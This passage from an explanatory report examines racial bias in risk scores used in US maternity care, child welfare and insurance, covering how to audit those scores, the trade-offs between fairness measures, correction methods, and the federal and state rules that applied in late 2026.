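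Mothers may not trust that the two uses are separate, because the same county department is responsible for both. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023), new mothers with complex needs often hesitate to ask for help because they fear that doing so will involve the child welfare system. A family with a low score can still get Hello Baby's more intensive help by asking for it or being referred by a clinician (Allegheny County, 2020).

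### Policies around pregnancy and birth

The evidence about race is strong for some of these policies and missing for others.

| Policy | What the score can trigger | Evidence on race |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage tier at admission | Blood tests and blood kept ready | Measured in maternity care |
| Medicaid pregnancy screening | Help from a nurse | Measured in maternity care, in very few women |
| Opioid risk score | A warning, or refusal of a painkiller | Only plausible |
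| Child-welfare screening score | An investigation by default | Measured in other care |
| Insurer's coverage algorithm | Refusal to pay | Only plausible |

#### Haemorrhage tiers

American hospitals commonly use a checklist to rate each woman's risk of haemorrhage as low, medium or high when she is admitted to give birth. The rating guides which blood tests she has in case she needs a transfusion. Nurses often complete the checklist by hand several times during a stay. In *The Performance of an Automated Risk Stratification Tool for Postpartum Hemorrhage Prediction* (2025), Musabeyezu, James and colleagues instead had software assign the rating from the electronic record at admission, before delivery and after the birth.

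The ratings separate risk poorly. With one common checklist, the haemorrhage rate was about 10% in both the medium and high tiers, and more than 40% of all haemorrhages were in the low tier. Checklists also differ in sensitivity. *Direct Comparison of Three Postpartum Hemorrhage Risk Assessment Tools*, a study of 525 births at one hospital, found that the checklist from the Association of Women's Health, Obstetric and Neonatal Nurses had the highest.

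Wang, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal Race and Clinical Vigilance in Obstetric Hemorrhage Management*, compared 3,188 women who were Hispanic or not white with 644 non-Hispanic white women at one hospital. The high tier included 15.3% of the Hispanic and non-white women and 11.1% of the white women. Measured blood loss reached a litre in 17.0% of the Hispanic and non-white women and 14.4% of the white women, but this difference could be due to chance. The two groups received similar drugs and procedures to stop bleeding. These figures do not suggest that the checklist understated the risk for Hispanic and non-white women, but they do not separate out Black women.

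At the New York hospital that began measuring blood loss, Katz and colleagues found no racial difference in the share of women with a high-risk score, yet measured haemorrhages were about one and a half times as common among Black women. If the score triggered the preparation of blood, a Black woman there was probably more likely to haemorrhage with no blood prepared. Timing may be part of the reason, because Black women at this hospital had more caesareans and a score calculated at admission cannot account for every emergency operation.

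*Effects of Race, Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Deprivation on Postpartum Haemorrhage* pooled studies from high-income countries and found that, on average, Black women had 1.16 times the odds of haemorrhage that white women had, a smaller difference than in New York. It also found evidence of publication bias, which may have inflated the difference. An accurate checklist might therefore place only a slightly larger share of Black women than white women in the high tier.

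#### Medicaid pregnancy screening

Medicaid plans use scores and checklists to choose pregnant members for case management. *Improving Access to Prenatal Care of High-Risk Pregnant Women in Houston, Texas* reports counts by race for a small nurse-led programme that sorted women by type of risk instead of using a prediction model. Black women were 10 of the 19 women at risk of medical complications and 15 of the 33 who had registered late for antenatal care. Judging whether the selection was fair would also require knowing how many Black women the programme screened and how ill they were.

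Because the programme treated late registration as a risk, its nurses were more likely to notice a woman who had missed early appointments. A score trained to predict cost could have moved her down the list.

#### Opioid risk scores

American authorities keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and software uses them to score each patient's risk of misusing opioids. According to *Automated opioid risk scores*, the dominant platform is Bamboo Health's NarxCare. Its scores are meant to help doctors decide what to prescribe and pharmacists decide whether to dispense it. The company does not publish the data sources behind the scores, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the scores.

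A woman recovering from a caesarean could go without adequate pain relief because of a high score. It is unclear whether this happens more or less often to Black women than to white women. *Disparities in postoperative opioid prescribing by race and ethnicity* found that Black patients in Northern California received 8.8% more opioid than white patients after a caesarean, or about 2.4 extra tablets. If a score counted tablets, that could raise Black women's scores. But elsewhere, Black women received the same amount of opioids as white women after birth, or less.

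Such a score can be wrong about most of the patients it flags. *Integrating human services and criminal justice data with claims data* describes a research model, separate from the score prescribers see, that predicted opioid overdoses among Medicaid patients in the following month. Of the 974 patients with the highest scores, 13 (1.33%) had an overdose. Offering all 974 an antidote to keep at home would be reasonable, but refusing them painkillers would deprive about 74 people who did not overdose for each one who did. The highest-scoring patients were more likely to be white.

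#### Child-welfare scores

Before Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, where an investigation is usually the default, it narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65%. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or 48%, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10).

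The county also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that it closed but where a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children.

The screening result comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the county could have contributed. The gap for all reports also widened again after the first year, but the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted. Two of the three researchers lead a wider research programme on such tools.

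The tool reduced the gap even though its label, removal to foster care, may be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on removals could learn some of that difference. The most likely reason the gap shrank is that the screeners' own judgement had been less consistent. After the county introduced the tool, the racial gap varied less from one screener to another.

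Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested a similar score in a randomised trial of 4,681 reports in another county. Teams could consult the score only for a randomly chosen group of reports, and no score automatically triggered an investigation. Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injury by 21% without changing the overall rate of investigation. Workers with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but this finding is less certain because only 4% of the children were Black.

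#### Insurers' coverage algorithms

An insurer can use a predicted need for care to decide what it will pay for. Suppose, hypothetically, that white women with severe pre-eclampsia have usually stayed in hospital for five days and equally ill Black women for four. A model trained on those stays would predict four days for a Black woman if its other inputs were close proxies for race. If the insurer then refused to pay for a fifth day, the refusal could be overturned only if she or the hospital had time to appeal.

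A refusal also affects later predictions. If the woman goes home after four days, the insurer's claims contain another four-day stay, and the next version of the model is trained on one more case suggesting that four days are enough.

### Police referrals after drug tests

Racial differences can enter the records before any model uses them. Hospitals test some mothers and newborns for drugs and report positive results to child welfare agencies, which may refer the parents to police or prosecutors. The Marshall Project (2026), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, counted more than 70,000 such referrals in 21 states over six years.

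A July 2026 analysis by race, *Moms of Black babies more likely to be flagged to police* (Castellano, 2026), reports that Black babies in eight states were about two and a half times as likely as white babies to be flagged to law enforcement. In Oklahoma, an estimated 1 in 11 Black babies were flagged, compared with 1 in 24 of all births in the earlier count. Over seven years, the eight states referred more than 14,000 cases involving Black newborns in which child welfare staff had not concluded that abuse or neglect took place. The analysis covers decisions by hospital staff and agencies, not by an algorithm.

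Part of the gap may come from who is tested, though the data do not explain it. SAN's *Black mothers more likely to be flagged to police* cites a 2007 finding that Black women and their newborns were 1.5 times as likely to be tested. ANSIRH, a reproductive health research group at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that rates of child welfare investigation linked to these reporting laws doubled in a decade, and that more than twice as many Black infants as white infants were investigated.

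The Marshall Project reports that the tests can give false positives as much as half the time, and that prescribed medicines, poppy seeds and legal cannabis products can cause them. Police in South Carolina arrested Ayanna Harris-Rashid, a Black mother, after she had used legal CBD gummies and a hemp ointment during pregnancy. She described a humiliating search, and the charge was eventually dropped. New Jersey now requires hospitals to confirm test results before reporting them to the authorities.

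A score that uses child welfare or jail records, as Allegheny County's does, could carry such errors forward. A false positive at one birth could lead to a report that raises the family's score years later.

The same finding at birth can also lead to help. Lysy reports that hospitals in Allegheny County refer families of drug-exposed infants directly to Hello Baby's most intensive service.

### The feedback loop

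A model can create evidence for its own predictions if a high score leads staff to look harder for the event it predicts. Suppose two clinics each care for 1,000 women, and 100 at each clinic have a complication. With routine care, staff record 55 of the 100 complications at clinic A and 45 of the 100 at clinic B. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5.5% at clinic A and 4.5% at clinic B.

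The hospital offers an extra check to women with a predicted risk of 5% or more, and home monitoring to those with 7% or more. The extra check raises the share of complications that staff record to 70%, and home monitoring raises it to 90%. The hospital retrains the model after each round.

| Recorded complications per 1,000 women | Clinic A | Clinic B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 55 | 45 | 1.2 |
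| After round 1 (extra check at A) | 70 | 45 | 1.6 |
| After round 2 (home monitoring at A) | 90 | 45 | 2.0 |

The women at the two clinics have the same true risk throughout. If most of the Black women attend clinic B, the model directs checks away from them, and the widening gap in the records makes the difference in checks look justified.

With a punitive score, the loop could work against Black women by drawing more attention to them. Suppose that 10% of both Black and white women would test positive for a drug, but staff test 30% of Black women and 20% of white women. The records will contain 30 positive results per 1,000 Black women and 20 per 1,000 white women. If a model trained on these records can distinguish the groups, and the hospital tests everyone with a predicted risk above 2.5% while testing others at the old rate, the next records will contain 100 and 20. The ratio between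 the groups will have grown from 1.5 to 5 in one round, with no difference in drug use.

Effective care can cause the opposite problem. If home monitoring at clinic A prevented half of the 100 complications and staff recorded 90% of the rest, the records would show 45, the same as at clinic B. The retrained model would give the women at clinic A a risk of 4.5%, and they would lose the monitoring that was protecting them.

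These loops are plausible in maternity care, but they require a label that depends on how closely staff monitor each woman and a developer who retrains the model on the new records. If staff weigh every woman's blood loss in the same way, a haemorrhage model's label will not depend on how closely they monitor her.

Allegheny County's screening tool meets some of the conditions for a feedback loop because it uses earlier reports as inputs. The racial gap in investigations among the highest-scoring reports nevertheless stayed narrower for the three years that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, but they did not set out to test for a loop, and three years may be too short to detect one.

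### Do people override the score?

An override can correct an error only if the person using the score has other information, enough time and the authority to act. The best evidence on whether people correct errors this way comes from child protection, not maternity care.

A technical fault once caused Allegheny County's tool to show some screeners incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. It did not find that their willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would have added to past injustice.

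GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that screeners' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the scores alone would have produced. One worker disregarded a prison term from ten years earlier because it had no bearing on the family's current situation. The researchers repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) after county staff told them about problems in how they had prepared the data. The figures in the GroupLens summary come from this second analysis.

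Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to make decisions alone. They instead compare screeners using the tool with screeners before it existed. Both results can be true, because screeners using the tool could have a smaller gap than either screeners or the tool alone. Similarly, in Grimon and Mills's simulations, teams with access to the score probably did better than the score alone would have.

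*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior screeners were far more likely than others to order an investigation, even for reports with the same score, while less experienced screeners followed the score more closely. High staff turnover may therefore leave fewer people with the experience to override a score, even if staff still have the right to.

There is less evidence about clinicians. Doctors who could choose patients for the care-management programme barely changed its racial mix, and some obstetricians supported vaginal birth for women whose scores fell below the cut-offs. Neither finding shows how often maternity staff override a haemorrhage score, or whether they do so differently for Black women. Staff can also override a score by ignoring its alert. Dos Santos and colleagues describe slower treatment of Black women after identical alerts, which suggests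 that staff discretion can introduce bias as well as remove it.

### Whether any death can be traced to a score

None of the studies of these policies attributes a maternal death, or any share of the racial gap in deaths, to a risk score. The closest evidence comes from Vaithianathan and colleagues, who compared the Hello Baby score with several outcomes it was not trained to predict, including the mother's death within three years of the birth. About 22 of the 52,520 mothers in their data had died. Lysy reports that the programme's tiers were correlated with maternal mortality. The score may help identify women in danger, but these findings do not show that using it harmed or protected anyone.

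Castellano quotes Miriam Mack, a lawyer at the advocacy group Movement for Family Power, as saying that police referrals probably contribute to depression and stress among Black women after birth and worsen the maternal mortality crisis. This is Mack's opinion, and it concerns referrals rather than scores.

To attribute a woman's death to a risk score, investigators would need to know her score, the threshold in force and the care a correct score would have brought her. They would also need good reason to think that this care would have saved her. State review committees read medical records, but those records may not show that a woman was never offered a nurse's visit.

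## Testing a score for bias, correcting it, and the legal duty to do so

Investigators can learn more about whether a score contributed to a woman's death if someone has already audited the score for bias. The hospital, the developer or an outsider can do the audit if they have each patient's score, race and outcome.

### The steps of an audit

A hypothetical hospital lends home blood-pressure cuffs to new mothers whose risk scores are above a threshold. The score predicts whether a doctor will diagnose high blood pressure in the six weeks after the birth. Auditing the score for racial bias takes four steps.

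1. Name the decision that the score controls and the cost of each kind of error. A needless cuff does little harm, so the auditors here should worry most about women who need a cuff and don't get one.
2. Compare the label with the real goal. The hospital wants to reach women whose blood pressure will become dangerous, but the label covers only those whom a doctor diagnosed.
3. Check calibration and errors in each group against an outcome that the label does not contain. The hospital could lend a cuff to every new mother for a year, whatever her score, and count those with a systolic reading of 160 or more.
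4. Count the women above the threshold in each group, and check how many of them had a dangerous reading.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) use diabetes to illustrate how to compare a model's label with its goal in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. They counted people as diabetic if a blood test in a national health survey showed diabetes or if a doctor had ever diagnosed it. If they had used only diagnoses, their models could have underestimated the risk in groups with less access to care.

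The blood-pressure audit might produce these figures.

| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Women scored | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Diagnoses predicted | 120 | 300 |
| Diagnoses recorded | 120 | 300 |
| Women with a dangerous reading | 200 | 360 |
| Women above the threshold | 200 | 500 |
| Women above the threshold with a dangerous reading | 90 | 200 |

The score is perfectly calibrated against its own label in both groups, and the threshold selects 10% of Black women and 8.3% of white women. However, the score catches 45% of the Black women who had a dangerous cuff reading, compared with 56% of the white women who did. This 11-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A manager who looked only at calibration and selection rates might wrongly think that the score favoured Black women.

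Lending out 8,000 cuffs would be expensive. The hospital could instead lend them to the 700 women above the threshold and a random quarter of the rest, then multiply the number of dangerous readings in that quarter by four. This would make the estimate less precise. The hospital cannot leave out the women below the threshold altogether, because they include everyone the score missed.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

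An auditor who finds a difference has to decide which measure to equalise. Suppose that 2.4% of Black women and 1.2% of white women have a severe complication, and a hospital wants its score to have 60% sensitivity and a 10% positive predictive value in both groups.

| Per 10,000 women | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a complication | 240 | 120 |
| Correct flags (60% of these) | 144 | 72 |
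| All flags (10% correct) | 1,440 | 720 |
| False alarms | 1,296 | 648 |
| Women without a complication | 9,760 | 9,880 |
| False-positive rate | 13.3% | 6.6% |

The false-positive rate is twice as high among Black women, and no change to the model can alter that while the other two measures keep these values. Let s be the sensitivity, v the positive predictive value and r the event rate. Among N women, the score flags s × r × N correctly. Each correct flag comes with (1 − v)/v false ones, and (1 − r) × N women have no event. The false-positive rate is therefore

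s × (1 − v)/v × r/(1 − r)

If a score has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups, its false positive rate is higher in the group with the higher event rate. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the event rates are the same or the score never gives a false alarm.

Equalising both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate between groups would make the positive predictive value differ instead. Which measures to equalise depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as with the Hello Baby score.

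### What corrections did

Changing the label in the cost-based score removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. Other methods keep the label and adjust the model, the training records or the threshold.

#### Recalibrating by group

Coots and colleagues estimated how much patients benefit when developers use race to calibrate a model for each group. They trained two diabetes risk models on data from about 18,000 people. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race. The model without race underestimated Asian people's risk and overestimated white people's.

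Correcting this brought little benefit. At the recommended threshold of 1.5%, 94% of people got the same advice from both models. Most of the others were near the threshold, where screening does about as much good as harm. Adding race improved the estimated overall benefit of screening by 0.2%. The calculation assumes that everyone who qualifies can have a blood test, that every test has the same cost, and that every detected case brings the same benefit. The loss from leaving race out could be larger in a programme with few places, where a woman just below the cut-off may have a lot to gain.

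Sometimes a better measurement can replace race. Coots and colleagues report that when laboratories dropped the race term from the older kidney equations, the results typically underestimated kidney function in Black patients. A newer equation adds cystatin C, a protein in the blood, and is approximately calibrated for both Black patients and other patients without using race.

#### Separate thresholds

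*Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) tested six corrections on 191,943 Arkansas births, using birth certificates linked with insurance claims. The models predicted which babies would weigh less than 2,500 grams, a label that depends much less on doctors' judgement than a diagnosis does. In the test records, 14.3% of Black women's babies and 7.3% of white women's had a low birth weight.

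The researchers tried six corrections. In three, they fitted a separate model for each group, removed the parents' race from the model, or copied records until every group had the same number of births. In the other three, they set separate thresholds for each group using the original model, the race-free model, or the model with equal numbers of births. All six raised accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, for Black women, but five lowered sensitivity, the share of actual cases the model identified.

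Separate thresholds on the original model had the largest effect. Accuracy for Black women rose from 50.8% to 73.5%, but sensitivity fell from 82.4% to 56.5%. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Per 1,000 Black women | Original model | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-weight births flagged | 118 | 81 |
| Low-weight births missed | 25 | 62 |
| False alarms | 467 | 203 |
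| All women flagged | 585 | 284 |

The researchers chose each group's threshold to maximise sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. This rule produced a higher threshold for Black women, who had higher average risk, so a Black woman needed a higher predicted risk than a white woman to qualify for help. The new threshold avoided 264 false alarms and missed 37 more low-weight births.

None of the six methods significantly changed the AUC for any group, so the models were no better at distinguishing the Black women at risk from the others. The separate thresholds only changed how many women scored above the cutoff.

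The researchers advise against all six methods because, when the flag brings extra support, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. This is sound advice for a cheap service, but the original model flagged more than half of all Black women, so a programme with places for a quarter of them would have to raise the threshold anyway.

#### Reweighting

Reweighting gives some training records more influence than others, so that group and outcome become statistically unrelated. Each record gets the weight

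P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

where each P is a share of the training records. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 sets of patients to find out who pays for this. In one of their conditions, a minority group made up a fifth of the patients and had an event rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The overall rate was therefore 10.7%. A minority patient with the event gets a weight of 0.107 ÷ 0.135, or 0.79, and a majority patient with the event gets 1.07.

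Reweighting therefore pulls both groups' predictions towards the overall rate. For example, a minority patient's predicted risk of 13.5% falls to 10.7%. The majority's predictions barely change, because the majority largely determines the overall rate.

In the simulation, the share of minority cases the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority patients. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more minority cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same pattern appeared with all six types of model the researchers tried.

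These simulated records were accurate. If staff under-record a minority group's cases, the group's recorded rate can fall below the average, and reweighting then raises its predictions and partly corrects the error. It can be hard to know whether records are accurate, as with postpartum depression. Members of minority groups are less likely to be screened or treated for it, and researchers disagree about whether its true rate differs by race. Ionescu and colleagues note that some models rated white women at higher risk than minority women even after correction for bias, probably because of unequal screening. They also cite a study by Wong and colleagues in which reweighting reduced missed cases in groups whose risk a model had underestimated, but was associated with underestimation in other groups.

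Staff already record a higher rate of severe maternal morbidity among Black women. If a fifth of the women are Black and the rates are 1.4% for Black women and 0.8% for the others, as in the 2023 national data, the overall rate is about 0.9%. Reweighting a logistic model that includes race to equalize the two groups' rates would cut Black women's predicted risk by about a third. A developer could then report a smaller racial gap in flags even though fewer Black women got help.

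#### Penalising missed cases

A developer can also build the correction into the fitting procedure. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, fitted a logistic regression by minimising

prediction error + Σ λ × n × (T_reference − T_group)

The sum covers each group that the developer wants to protect. T is the average predicted risk among people who went on to have the event, n is the size of the group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives Black patients who later have kidney failure lower scores than comparable patients in the reference group, the penalty raises Black patients' scores. With an extremely large λ, the model would give everyone in the reference group a risk of 0 and everyone in the protected groups a risk of 1, so the developer has to choose λ carefully.

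Nakamoto and colleagues applied the method to primary-care patients with chronic kidney disease, with penalties for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. They report that fairness improved substantially for several groups, with no appreciable loss in overall fit. The reweighting simulation shows that overall fit can stay the same while errors move from one group to another, so a hospital that uses such a model should also ask for the number of missed cases in each group, including the reference group.

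### Judging a score by what happens to patients

Coots and colleagues argue that developers should stop trying to equalise such statistics, and that a score is fair if it leads to the decisions that do patients the most good. Their main example is lung cancer screening. A scan can find a tumour early, but a false alarm can lead to a painful biopsy or surgery. Developers set the threshold at the risk where the expected benefit equals the expected harm, which is 2% here, so a scan should do the typical person more good than harm only above that risk.

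The researchers used the records of a large screening trial and a model that includes race. The last two columns show the thresholds that would give every group the same screening rate as white people, or the same share of missed cancers.

| | Above the 2% threshold | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening (62%) | Threshold for equal misses (about 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
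| White people | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Hispanic people | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian people | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

With equal screening rates, a Black person with a risk of 2.4% would lose a scan that was likely to help, and an Asian person with a risk of 1.3% would get one that was likely to do harm. Equalising missed cancers has similar effects. A policy meant to be fair could therefore leave members of every minority group worse off.

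Coots and colleagues advise researchers to stop comparing how often a calculator recommends labour to Black and white women who have had a caesarean. If the groups' chances of a vaginal birth really differ, recommending labour at equal rates would steer some women into it, and others away from it, against their interests.

Nakamoto and colleagues defend a statistic that Coots and colleagues reject, arguing that equal sensitivity is a suitable goal when a missed diagnosis does much more harm than a false alarm. But if missed cases do that much harm, the hospital has a reason to lower the threshold for everyone, since a missed case is no less harmful in one group than in another. Lowering the threshold works for blood tests and scans, which are available to anyone who qualifies, but not for a programme with a fixed number of places, where helping one woman means turning another away. Coots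 and colleagues accept that policymakers may then want some parity between groups, even if that means giving a kidney to a healthier Black patient before a sicker white one. They want the policy to state that choice openly instead of hiding it in a formula that misreports kidney function.

The outcome used to measure benefit can itself be biased. One lung cancer model predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, partly because of poverty and poor access to care, so the model can rate a scan as less valuable for a Black person than for a white person with the same cancer risk. Coots and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and it is a serious one for anyone who ranks patients by expected benefit.

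The approach also requires accurate risk estimates. Coots and colleagues describe a heart-failure score that rates Black patients at lower risk of dying in hospital because fewer of the Black patients in its training records died. Those patients may have had unusually good access to cardiologists. In a hospital that treats poorer patients, the score might underestimate Black patients' risk, and following it would not produce the best outcomes. A maternity score trained on records that miss more of Black women's complications could have the same problem.

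Outcomes are the better test of whether a corrected score is an improvement, but they cannot replace an audit of the label, the quantity the score is trained to predict. As Coots and colleagues acknowledge, judging by outcomes also does not settle how to weigh the stigma that a race term may reinforce.

### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. In May 2024, HHS published a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and paper flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The rule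 therefore appears to cover a haemorrhage checklist that a nurse fills in by hand.

The rule generally bans discrimination through the use of patient care decision support tools, according to AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, part of a database of AI laws. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools have inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination for each of those tools, according to the copy on CustomsMobile (2024), a site that reprints federal regulations.

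The old calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean clearly falls under all three parts of the rule because it included race terms. The cost-based score left race out, but its inputs included age and sex, which are also on the list, so the duty to identify and reduce risk still applies. Read literally, that duty covers any risk of discrimination from using the score, including racial discrimination. A hospital could argue for a narrower reading, in which an age input obliges it to check only for age discrimination.

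The rule does not define an audit, set a limit on differences between groups or ban race as an input. A hospital that listed its tools and tested the important ones for racial bias would have a much stronger case that it made a reasonable effort than one that relied on a vendor's assurance.

#### Enforcement since 2025

Hospitals had to comply with the decision-tool rule by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology warned at the time that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear because the department was reorganising, its priorities were changing, and it had removed several online compliance guides.

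In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among those parts, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The larger change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Agencies' Title VI regulations also used to ban disparate impact, the legal term for practices that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intention. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to abandon that approach. The Justice Department gave up its power to bring such cases that December (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025), and HHS followed in July 2026. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible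 evidence of intentional discrimination.

The developers of the cost-based score left race out, and the harm came from using cost as the label. This change removes a regulator's ability to challenge such a score for its effects, and it would be much harder to prove that anyone intended them.

*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, reports that the July change is limited to Title VI. The Section 1557 rule on decision tools therefore still applies in December 2026. But the rule's general ban depends on what counts as discrimination, and an office that has rejected liability for disparate impact under Title VI may also read Section 1557 narrowly.

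#### Corrections that use race

The July 2026 rule may also affect how hospitals correct a score. LeadingAge notes that HHS removed a provision that allowed organisations to give special consideration to race in order to extend their benefits to groups they had served poorly. A hospital that lowered its threshold only for Black women would now have a weaker defence against a claim of intentional discrimination.

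HHS is also applying Section 1557 to selection decisions outside patient care. In September, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. Medical risk scores raise different questions from admissions, because a patient's race may be associated with a real difference in medical risk. Even so, a hospital's lawyers will probably prefer a better label, or an input such as measured blood pressure, to a race-specific threshold, because those changes apply the same rule to every patient. Comparing a score's errors by race carries much less legal risk than selecting patients by race, because the comparison does not change any patient's treatment.

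### Transparency rules for predictive tools

A hospital can test a vendor's model more easily if it knows how the vendor built it. Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to give users this information for predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

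ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. Developers decide whether their products fit this definition, and ONC does not check.

For each tool, the developer has to manage the risks and supply 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these cover, among other things, who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its training data, its known risks, and how the developer tested and maintains it. This is roughly the information an auditor needs for the first two steps of an audit, but the hospital decides which of its staff can see it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to ask for access.

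ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to "fully remove" it, along with 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the requirement for information on predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the savings from the whole rule, and most of the criteria the rule removes have nothing to do with AI.

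ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January. The old requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December.

ONC had presented the source attributes as a way to help hospitals comply with the civil-rights rule. From the end of December, hospitals will still have to find out which of their tools use race, sex or age, but the certification programme will no longer require vendors to tell them. Hospitals can ask for the information in their purchasing contracts. Large health systems have the bargaining power to get it, but small hospitals, which are also the least able to test a model on their own patients, may not.

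### The Food and Drug Administration and the states

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that gives a clinician recommendations if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A points score for haemorrhage that shows the midwife each item would normally be exempt. A model that gives unexplained warnings based on hundreds of inputs is more likely to count as a device. The Act also excludes software for administrative support, so the FDA generally does not regulate a score an insurer uses to manage payments.

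The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper about the technology's "unique risks" and potential in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper creates no duties for hospitals or developers.

State laws add some protection. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use algorithms to review requests for care, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also bars insurers from using these tools in discriminatory ways. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under it a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A patient harmed by a biased label would therefore face the same difficulty in showing intent as under Title VI.

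### What an injured patient could claim

Suppose a biased score keeps a Black woman out of a monitoring programme, and she has a stroke two weeks after giving birth. She can complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate the hospital and seek changes. A complaint does not normally bring her compensation.

She would have to sue to get compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over a disparate impact, though they can still sue over intentional discrimination. If the score had lowered her result because of her race, the formula would be strong evidence that the hospital had treated her differently, although the hospital could reply that it had followed accepted medical guidance. A score that left out race but was trained on cost would give her much less evidence of intent. Courts have disagreed about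 whether Section 1557 allows suits over racial effects without proof of intent.

Her more promising claim is probably negligence under state law, which does not depend on race. She would argue that a competent hospital would have tested the score, or that a competent doctor would have noticed her symptoms whatever her score. The federal rule could help show what a careful hospital does. She could also sue the company that made the software, but it would probably argue that the hospital chose the threshold and that clinicians made the decisions.

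Proving that the score caused her injury would be difficult. Suppose that monitoring lowers the risk of stroke from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 among women like her. It would then prevent one in four of the strokes that occur without it, so the chance that it would have prevented hers is 25%. Courts usually require more than 50%, which on figures like these means that monitoring would have to more than halve the risk. Some states allow a smaller claim for the loss of a chance of a better outcome.

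Even when an audit can easily show a bias that harms hundreds of women, any one of them may find it almost impossible to prove in court. Her original score may also be gone, because a hospital that recalculates scores every few hours may not keep the old ones.
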